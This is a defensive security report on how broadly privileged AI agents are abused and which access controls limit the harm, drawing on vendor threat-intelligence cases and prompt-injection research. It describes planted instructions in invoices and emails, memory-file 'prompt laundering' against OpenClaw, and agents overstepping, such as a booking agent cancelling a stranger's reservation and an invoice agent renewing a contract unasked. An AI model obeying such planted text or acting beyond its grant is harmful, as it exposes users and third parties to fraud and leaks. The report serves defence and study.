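# Abuse of Broadly Privileged AI Agents, and the Access Controls Vendors and Researchers Should Build

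## What a broadly privileged agent is and how it can be abused

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal that someone has set. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, while an agent with access to the mail server can also send it, look up the reply a day later and act on it. To do such work, an agent needs accounts, passwords and access to files, which people lend it or create for it. An agent is broadly privileged when its access extends well beyond what any one task requires, for instance to a whole mailbox when the task concerns a single message.

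Broad access saves trouble, because nobody has to work out in advance what the agent will need. But anyone who gains control of the agent, or of its passwords, can reach everything the agent can. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, which is hard to reconcile with using them only for low-risk tasks.

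Limiting what a program may do is a much older problem than AI agents, and much of the vocabulary dates from the shared computers of the 1970s. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on agent security, and *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

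### An office agent and its parts

A firm might use an agent in its accounts department to read the shared mailbox, prepare a weekly report on what the firm owes, and pay invoices through the firm's bank. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that connects the agent to its own systems and sets the agent's permissions. The clerk who gives the agent instructions is the user, and the company that supplies the software is the vendor.

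The agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. The software around the model, called a harness, connects it to tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox" or "submit a payment". The harness gives the model the clerk's instruction and a list of these tools. When the model's output includes a request for a tool, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the computer it runs on. Separate controls are needed for that.

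The mail server and the bank both require proof of identity, so the harness presents a credential, such as a password, a key or a temporary token. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication verifies the requester's identity. Authorisation gives a principal (any person, service or agent to which a system can assign permissions) access to a particular resource. A bank can correctly authenticate the office agent by its genuine credential and still pay a fraudster, because the bank lets the agent do too much or because the wrong person is controlling the agent.

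*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, separates four layers of authorisation that people confuse in everyday speech. In the office example, the clerk's authority is everything the clerk may access or do, which covers the mailbox, the ledger and payments of up to £10,000. A permission is one specific operation that a policy allows, such as paying a supplier on the approved list. A grant is the part of the clerk's authority that the agent receives for a task, under conditions, such as paying this week's invoices, up to £2,000 each, until Friday. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of something sensitive or of a wider grant, such as the finance manager signing off a payment of £6,500.

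Connecting a tool makes an agent able to call it, but the agent is authorized to do so only if its grant allows it. Permission for one step does not extend to the next. To prepare its weekly report, the agent needs access to the ledger. If it sends the figures to an outside analysis service, it also needs permission to disclose them to that service, and it needs a further permission to email the finished report to the firm's auditor.

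### Three ideas about access

Least privilege is the principle that a principal should hold only the permissions its task needs. An agent that only writes the weekly report should be able to read the ledger but should have no payment tool. Those permissions are easy to state for a payroll program, because a programmer wrote down its every step. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict its actions at the time of deployment. The office agent may discover halfway through a job that an invoice refers to a contract in a folder it has no permission to read. Opening every folder in advance would abandon least privilege, but if the firm opens none, the agent stops and the clerk has to do the work.

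Complete mediation means checking every protected operation each time it is requested. Systems often check once and reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component inside it, and the agent keeps relying on the old "allow" decisions to call account-management functions that should require a fresh check per request. With complete mediation, the bank would check the payee and amount of each payment the office agent requests, however recently the agent logged in.

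Ambient authority is the opposite practice, and the normal one on office computers. *Capability Myths Demolished* defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. (In the title, "capability" means a kind of access token, not what an AI model is able to do.) The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where whether a door opens depends on who walks up to it. File permissions on Unix systems work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a token, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under.

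Suppose the office agent runs under the clerk's own login. The agent can then open every file the clerk can, whatever its current task. If a misleading email sends the model looking for the payroll file, the operating system checks the clerk's account and opens the file. If the harness instead held only a token for one payment to one supplier, it would have no credential for the payroll file, and the attempt would fail even if the email had completely misled the model.

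### What an agent can do and what it may do

An agent's capability and its authority contribute separately to the harm it can do. A mediocre model with full access to a bank account can misread £1,200.00 as £120,000 and pay the larger amount. Even a brilliant model can do very little if it can read only one folder and has no write access, as long as those limits hold.

The Australian Signals Directorate writes that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. This is true where every system enforces the limits that people think they have set, but in practice systems accept some actions their owners haven't authorised. A weak model mostly avoids these actions because it never finds them, while a stronger model with the same permissions may find them while trying to be helpful. The harm an agent can do may therefore grow when the vendor ships a better model,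 even if the deployer changes nothing.

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

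Suppose the office agent's bank connection accepts payments of up to £10,000 to any account, its mailbox holds five years of correspondence, and it can write to any address. All of that is its reachable surface. The firm then restricts payments to suppliers on an approved list and requires the finance manager to approve anything above £2,000. This shrinks the blast radius, because the agent can no longer send money to a stranger's account unless it can also edit the supplier list. It can still pay real suppliers twice, read the whole mailbox, and send the contents anywhere.

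The approval rule applies to each payment separately, so the maximum completed effect is more than £2,000. The agent could make thirty payments of £1,900, a total of £57,000, without the finance manager seeing any of them. A cap on total payments would limit this to £5,000 a day if set at that amount. For email, the worst completed effect is the disclosure of five years of correspondence, which a payment cap would not prevent. OpenAI makes a similar point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before sending limits what the agent sends, but it has already read the sensitive records and may disclose them along some other permitted path. Deployers do better to measure the risks to money and data separately, because a single figure would hide this difference.

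### Three forms of abuse

A person abuses an agent by deliberately using it, or the authority people have given it, to cause harm. That person may be the agent's user, an outsider who takes control of the agent, or a thief who uses its credentials directly, without the agent.

A user can direct an agent to do harm. The clerk might tell the office agent to send forged invoices to the firm's customers, and people have already used agents in real attacks. In these cases the agent is obeying the person it should normally obey. Permissions that the user controls do little to stop this, because the user can widen them. Protection has to come from a vendor that declines to serve the user or trains its model to refuse, an employer that sets limits the user cannot change, or the target's own defences.

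An outsider can hijack someone else's agent, usually by prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and treats as an instruction. An invoice might include a line in small print asking for a copy of the supplier list. The user does nothing wrong, and the attacker gains the agent's authority without having an account at the firm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent much like the office agent, with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems and permissions that were reviewed only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs record these as a trusted agent's normal actions, which delays detection. The example illustrates a risk and isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

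Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. In the standard example, which Miller and colleagues retell, a compiler has the right to write to a billing file. A user without that right could name the billing file as the output file, and the compiler would overwrite the bills. The user needed no stolen password, and the compiler worked as written. Agents are easier to confuse because they don't require instructions in a fixed format, as a compiler does. An agent that reads mail, for example, takes in any text strangers send. Information-flow control addresses this with rules on how data may influence an agent's actions and who may receive the data.

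An attacker can steal an agent's credentials without manipulating the agent itself. Agents authenticate themselves with keys and tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, stored credentials in plain text, where any other process on the machine could read them. Someone who copies the office agent's bank token can pay invoices from a computer elsewhere. Training the model to refuse harmful requests won't prevent this, because the thief doesn't use the model.

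One attack can take more than one form. A hijacker may plant an instruction that induces an agent to reveal its keys, and then steal them. The distinction between hijacking and theft still matters because the useful response changes once the keys are stolen. Shutting down the agent ends a hijacking, but a copied key stays valid until it expires or somebody revokes it.

### When an agent exceeds its authority and nobody abuses it

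A broadly privileged agent can cause harm even when nobody abuses it. OpenAI describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices that its firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing would stall without the service, so the agent tries to pay for a renewal. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, and every technical check can pass. But renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

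OpenAI compares how an employee and a conventional program would handle the renewal. The employee recognises that it is a new commitment and asks a superior. The program stops because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent can infer that renewing serves its goal and go ahead. It has the employee's flexibility but doesn't reliably recognise where the job ends. Permission to pay invoices only for existing commitments, with separate approval required for new ones, would have prevented this. Lower payment limits would not have, because the amount wasn't the problem.

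A similar case actually occurred in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described it in a notice of 11 August: an AI assistant had reserved gym classes beyond the permitted booking period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user, who was fourth in line for a class, had asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent tried cancelling the first person's reservation, which worked and moved the user up to third. He had not explicitly approved the cancellation, and the agent could not reverse it. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's message to the user: "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations." (An API is an interface that lets other software use a system.) *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) also attributes the removal to a missing safeguard in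 the booking system.

The Directorate relies on an ABC News report, and the details of the cancellation come from the agent's own message, so it is uncertain exactly what happened inside the booking system. On the reported facts, this was a clear failure of complete mediation. The system may well have identified the caller, but it never checked whether that caller was allowed to cancel that reservation.

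Advice that concentrates on agents' permissions does not fit this case well. Booking gym classes is a low-risk task, yet a stranger was harmed through a fault in a third party's software, and the user could not narrow a permission that the gym had never meant to grant. This is the gap between what owners authorise and what systems accept. Schneier concludes that AIs will find and exploit any vulnerability. One missing check is weak evidence for such a broad claim, although a fault this simple takes little skill to exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate treats the episode as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, especially those that may affect other people or outside services.

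Asking to jump a queue is not entirely innocent, but the user asked about his own place in the line, and nothing in the reported request told the agent to cancel anyone's booking. If he had learned of the flaw and then told the agent to remove the other two people ahead of him, he would have been directing the agent to do harm, even though the software and the missing check were the same.

### Two hard cases

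An employee can turn an employer's agent against the employer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that has broad write access so that it can install security updates on a company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group.

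The insider gives instructions through the ordinary channel, so this is a user directing an agent to do harm. It is also a confused deputy, because the authority in play belongs to the agent and exceeds the insider's own. The definition of a grant shows what went wrong. If a grant is part of the user's authority, within the bounds of the organisation's policy, then

G ⊆ U ∩ P

where G is what the agent may do on this request, U is what the requester may do and P is what the policy allows. The update agent worked from its own standing permissions and never consulted U. In the accounts department, a clerk who may order reports but not payments should get no payments out of the office agent however the clerk words the request. A clerk who may make payments is another matter. That clerk could defraud the firm without the agent, which adds speed and perhaps cover, and the remedies are the ones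 firms already use against embezzlement, such as a second signature.

The employee might also hide an instruction in a supplier's invoice and wait for a colleague to have the agent process it. This is hijacking, even though the attacker works for the company, because an outsider is anyone whose instructions the agent should not follow for the current task.

The other hard case is a criminal who runs an agent on a stolen account. Suppose the criminal steals the password to a small firm's account with an AI vendor and uses the agent there to break into other companies. This is a case of a user directing an agent to do harm, even though the criminal became a user by theft. The firm has to pay the bill and may also lose its reputation, but the main victims are the companies the criminal breaks into. The vendor's checks on its customers may not help, because the firm passed them legitimately.

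If the firm's mailbox and bank are already connected to the stolen account, the criminal can also use the firm's own authority, which makes the case credential theft in the full sense as well. The vendor has to notice that someone else is using the account. The firm has to cut the connections to its mail and bank. Closing the account may not do this, because tokens already issued to other services can still work afterward. Identifying whose authority the criminal is using at each step helps responders work out who can withdraw it.

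OpenAI sorts attacks and failures into eight classes by technique, from prompt injection to tampering with logs. This report instead groups the main kinds of control by who abuses the agent, as follows.

| Control | A user directs the agent to do harm | An outsider hijacks the agent | A thief uses its credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor checks on users, and refusals by the model | Main barrier, though a stolen account can get past the checks on users | Refusals help if the model recognises the planted instruction | No effect once the thief bypasses the model |
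| Permissions limited to the task | Help if the deployer sets them and the user cannot widen them | Cap the harm | Cap the harm, if the credential carries the same limits |
| Information-flow control | Little effect on users who misuse their own data | Main barrier | No effect outside the harness |
| Approval by a person | Helps if the approver is someone other than the user | Helps if the approver notices | Helps only if the bank or mail server itself demands it |
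| Short-lived credentials and revocation | Cut off a user after discovery | Limit how long the hijacker can act | Main barrier |
| Checks by the affected service on every operation | Stop whatever the user has no right to do | Stop whatever the agent has no right to do | Stop whatever the credential does not cover |

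## Users who direct agents to do harm

Most of the public evidence about users who direct agents to do harm comes from the companies that sell the models. Since 2025, Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of extortion, espionage, surveillance, fraud and propaganda.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to extort money from organisations in several countries. Claude Code can run commands on the user's computer. The criminal may have attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

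The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, collected passwords and moved through the networks it entered. It copied personal, medical and financial records, then used the financial records to work out how much each victim could pay. It also wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of encrypting them as ransomware gangs usually do.

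The criminal wrote a standing instruction file that contained preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. According to Anthropic, the agent itself still made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic does not say how much anyone paid, so the known harm is the data theft.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

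In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

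The attackers built a harness that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the attackers told the model that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. The harness tracked the whole attack and moved it from one stage to the next. It mostly used open-source tools that security testers also use.

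Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. Anthropic's shorter public summary gives a figure of perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. The attackers had a practical reason to keep these approvals, because Claude frequently overstated its findings, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

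The 80 to 90% figure leaves out the work of building the harness. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the harness and that this was the hardest part of the system. He estimates that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Security specialists disputed how much of this was new. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher in Britain, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack, and that existing defences could already detect the techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,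 credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers suspected a marketing tactic. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

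Beaumont and Easterly question the novelty and the detail, but neither denies that the intrusions happened. Their complaint about detail is fair. Without the prompts and logs, nobody outside Anthropic can check the 80 to 90% figure, so it should count as a company estimate. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That explanation is less necessary now that Anthropic has found many other state-linked users on Claude, often hiding behind foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections.

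### Intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic presents the cases as its most notable and says they are not typical misuse. The table gives Anthropic's account of four intrusion campaigns.

| Who directed the agents | What the agents did | What people still did | Reported harm |
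|---|---|---|---|
| Operators whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns, sorted stolen data and rebuilt malware whenever a security product detected it | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions | More than 20 organisations targeted; mail stolen from at least eight; over 300,000 national identity records taken |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Explored victims' systems, wrote and ran scripts, and copied out data | Set general goals and made the extortion demands | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider; data of roughly 200 customers taken from another firm |
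| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Searched network equipment and security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Built the workflows and took part in live intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted; student data and citizens' home addresses taken |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Explored targets, reviewed code and extracted records | Chose political targets and published a search site for looking people up by name | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes taken, including party members' records |

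Some of these attacks were very fast. ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says agents did nearly all the work. In another case, attackers started with one stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later.

The attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Anthropic argues that agents now let one person run many break-ins that used to need a team. It adds that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step. An attack's degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it did.

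The operators of the Russian campaign compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach guests' devices. Anthropic notes that Microsoft, which also saw part of the campaign, published its own report on this method in July 2026. Microsoft's report supports the account of the method but doesn't confirm what Claude contributed.

### Stolen AI keys

Several of these attackers did not pay for the AI they used. A company's software reaches a vendor's model with an API key, a credential the vendor also uses to identify whom to bill. The hacktivist operated for a month using only stolen keys, switching among them so that the traffic blended in with the rightful owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

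According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key can sell it, run attacks at the owner's expense, and have the activity appear under the owner's name. This is the stolen-account case from the previous section, and it has happened repeatedly.

Some users who direct agents to do harm are professional criminals. One group sold discounted access to Claude but connected buyers to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic logins for resale. A Russian-speaking extortionist obtained an AI company's keys by planting instructions in its automated testing system, then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The extortionist was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed. Anthropic says the stolen keys came from its customers' systems and that the attacker never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

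### Surveillance, fraud and influence operations

Other users did not need to break into anything. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Claude did most of the engineering and, at the consultant's request, removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes dossiers on phone numbers. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local models.

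Weapons developers in northern Yemen had also become partly independent of Claude by the time Anthropic banned them, because they had simulation tools that worked offline. They had used several copies of Claude Code as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets, and had test-fired one rocket, apparently without success.

A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to try to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator directed the approach and offered payment, while Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated replies as they arrived. Claude declined several of the operator's worst requests, including help with covert interrogation. In a separate case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control.

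The largest fraud case involved a Chinese studio with more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people who believed they were meeting other users. The personas ran on their own and sent about 2.4 million messages. Recruited workers did what the model could not, such as live video calls. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play app, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic reports the number of people reached but not how much money they lost.

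Users can commit fraud with less automation than this. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to win and keep remote programming jobs under false identities. They seemed unable to write basic code without Claude. Their employers then gave them access as they would any new hire.

Influence operations produced a lot of text but often reached few people. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most drew little visible response. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic reached a real audience because a radio station broadcast the material every day. In both cases, people chose the political message. AI made the text easy to produce, but the operators still needed a way to reach an audience.

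One operation relied more heavily on an agent. People whom Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had a shared agent study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then told it to pose as that person. The agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an agent.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes similar abuse, including romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. In one case, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user, who had ties to Chinese law enforcement, had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

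### A study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what ordinary misuse looks like. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose this subset of banned accounts because there was enough detail to match each person's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

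Each account gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: the threat the person appears to pose, the model's contribution to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues add the components so that someone who has built working malware still counts even if no victim is known. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. The score ranks cases by how much concern they deserve and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

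The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a change in what people used the model for. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while the development of attack tools fell by 12%. Better detection explains this change less easily, though it could if Anthropic had become especially good at spotting live intrusions.

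The study also says that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but its data can't establish that. The researchers selected accounts for their level of detail, so a larger share of risky accounts in the sample doesn't show how many attackers there are.

Most of the 832 accounts used AI to prepare attacks, and 69% developed tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. This may partly result from the scoring method, since a score that counts the model's contribution to harm will tend to be higher when the model works inside a victim's network.

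### Whether agents make misuse worse

Guru and colleagues found that risk scores were statistically indistinguishable across the chat interface, the API and the coding agent, even though an agent lets a user hand over a whole sequence of actions. Eighty per cent of the accounts misused Claude Code.

GTG-1002 reached the maximum score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to how its operators automatically chained the stages of an attack. The group used 30 techniques, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30, so the number of techniques does not explain the score.

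These findings are compatible because the interface someone chose is weak evidence of what they did with it. One person can ask Claude Code for a single malicious script and run it by hand, while another can build a harness around the same product that carries out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. Someone with only an API key can also build an agent.

Averages also hide rare cases, so comparing the interfaces' average scores could miss an extremely dangerous user. About 666 of the 832 accounts used Claude Code. If one of them scored 100 instead of the overall average of 46.8, that group's average would rise by only 0.08 points.

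A more basic limit is that every account in the study belonged to someone Anthropic had already banned, so it compares abusers with other abusers. To learn whether agents lead more people to attempt attacks, researchers would need the rates of misuse among all users of chat products and among all users of agents, which Guru and colleagues don't report. The evidence does support the narrower claim that agents let a determined attacker do more work in less time.

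### What the vendors cannot see

A vendor can see how its own models are used, but often little else. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. If one model refuses a request, its vendor may never learn whether another model accepted it.

Anthropic also decides which cases to publish and designed the risk score it applies to them. It has a commercial interest in publicizing dramatic cases, which advertise Claude's capabilities, and in playing down frequent misuse, which would embarrass the company. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

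Google has a wider view because its Mandiant teams investigate break-ins at victims' own sites. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and malware development. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds the first case in which the company believes attackers used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attackers planned a wide-scale attack, which Google thinks it may have prevented.

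Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek, a Chinese model, through an agent framework and controlled the agent by text message. The agent searched for targets, found attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent attempted more than 460 targets and compromised none of them on its own. The attacker broke into three by hand. The case independently confirms that people run such campaigns, and it helps balance reports that concentrate on successes.

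### Permissions on the attacker's side and the victim's

Least privilege cannot restrain a user who sets the permissions, and an approval step protects a victim only if the approver has some reason to protect the victim. Anthropic's reconstruction of a session from the 2025 extortion case shows that the criminal had switched off the agent's requests for confirmation. The GTG-1002 attackers kept the approval steps but used them to catch the model's mistakes.

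The attacker doesn't set the victim's permissions, however. In the DeepSeek campaign, two autonomous attempts failed because one system had automatic login switched off and the other required users to authenticate. Unit 42 called the margin narrow and warned that targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable. These ordinary precautions worked without anyone having to recognise that an AI was attacking.

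Authentication won't stop an attacker who has a valid password or finds a flaw in the login system, as happened with the three victims of the manual attacks. In those cases, least privilege limits what the attacker can reach. A criminal's agent using the accounts clerk's password would still face the bank's payment limits, but it could copy the whole mailbox in minutes.

The theft of data from roughly 200 customers of one software firm shows the same problem on a larger scale. If a supplier can read all its customers' data at any time, an intruder who takes over the supplier's access can too. Narrowing that access would reduce the loss, and short-lived credentials would give an intruder less time to use stolen ones.

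None of this would have helped the 25,000 people on the dating apps, because the fraud worked through conversation and needed no access to their systems. Phone subscribers in Mali could not restrict a platform built for their own state's intelligence service. In such cases the vendor is better placed to intervene, by filtering requests, verifying users or banning accounts, but it must act before the user finishes building the tool.

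## Outsiders who take over someone else's agent

Hijacking works because the agent already has access that the attacker lacks. The compiler example of a confused deputy was a real accident in the 1970s, and its details show why the problem is hard to fix.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file, in its own directory, on which language features people used. To allow this, Tymshare's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records.

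A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write in the file's directory, so it let the debugging output overwrite the bills.

Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. The obvious repairs fail. The compiler can't refuse every file in its own directory, because some customers may have legitimate access to files there. If it refuses only the billing file, other sensitive files remain exposed, and somebody has to update the compiler whenever a new one appears.

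Tymshare added a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protecting.

Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and cannot keep their authority separate. His preferred solution was a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

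### Why a language model is easier to confuse

A language model can mistake the data it reads for a command, an error Hardy's compiler would never make with a comment in the source code. The harness puts the clerk's request, the tool descriptions and the contents of each email into one stream of text, and the model generates its output from all of it. The harness can mark where an email begins and ends, and vendors train models to ignore instructions inside those marks, but this training only creates a tendency, which the right wording can overcome.

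The agent then acts with its user's authority. When the model requests a tool, the request does not show whether the clerk's words or a stranger's prompted it. The rule that an agent may do only what the requester may do therefore gives little protection against hijacking. It would have stopped the insider who had an update agent delete firewall logs, because the insider had no right to delete them. In a hijacking, the apparent requester is the clerk, who is allowed to search the mailbox and pay invoices. The bank and the mail server cannot detect that the request really came from whoever wrote the email.

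### An invoice with a planted instruction

Suppose a fraudster sends the accounts department an invoice and, in small print, asks any AI that reads it for a copy of the supplier list and a payment of £1,900 to an unfamiliar bank account. The clerk doesn't notice the small print and tells the office agent to process the week's invoices.

| Stage | What depends on the model's judgement | What depends on permissions |
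|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Nothing | Whether mail from unknown senders reaches the agent |
| The agent reads it | Whether the model treats the passage as an instruction | Nothing |
| The agent looks for the supplier list | Whether the model requests the file | Whether the agent can open the file |
| The agent emails the list | Whether the model requests the email | Whether the mail server accepts an unfamiliar address |
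| The agent pays the fraudster | Whether the model requests the payment | Whether the bank accepts a payee who is not on the approved list |
| The agent saves a note for next week | Whether the model copies the passage into the note | Whether the agent can write to its own memory |
| The agent reports to the clerk | Whether the model mentions the payment | Whether the clerk also gets a record directly from the bank |

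If the passage fools the model completely, the fraudster gets both the money and the list, provided the bank accepts payments to any account and the mail server accepts any address. A bank that accepts only payments to approved suppliers would still block the transfer. The finance manager would not have a chance to stop it, because £1,900 is below the £2,000 threshold for approval.

A hijacked agent can still email the supplier list outside the firm unless someone has restricted where it can send mail. The agent probably needs to read the list to check payees, so denying it the file isn't practical. If the agent can also add names to the approved list, the bank's restriction offers very little protection, since a hijacked agent can add the fraudster and then pay.

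### Documented cases

Criminals have used this method, including the extortionist who stole an AI company's keys through its automated testing system. But most public cases are demonstrations by security researchers, which show that an attack works on a real product but not how often attackers use it against victims.

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The flaw was harmful because the assistant had access to private data while also reading mail from strangers. Microsoft had fixed it in May and knew of no compromised customers.

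The open-source agent OpenClaw keeps daily memory files to keep track of earlier work. According to ClawBeat's *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering* (2026), the security company IronCore Labs found a way to attack the agent through these files. The company's direct attacks failed. OpenClaw labels untrusted text, and the model behind it, ChatGPT 5.4, has a reported detection rate of 99.8%. But after the agent blocked a planted instruction, it sometimes copied or summarised the instruction in that day's memory file. It later read the file as its own trusted notes, with nothing to show that the line came from an attacker. One such entry was about sending emails with attachments to the attacker's address.

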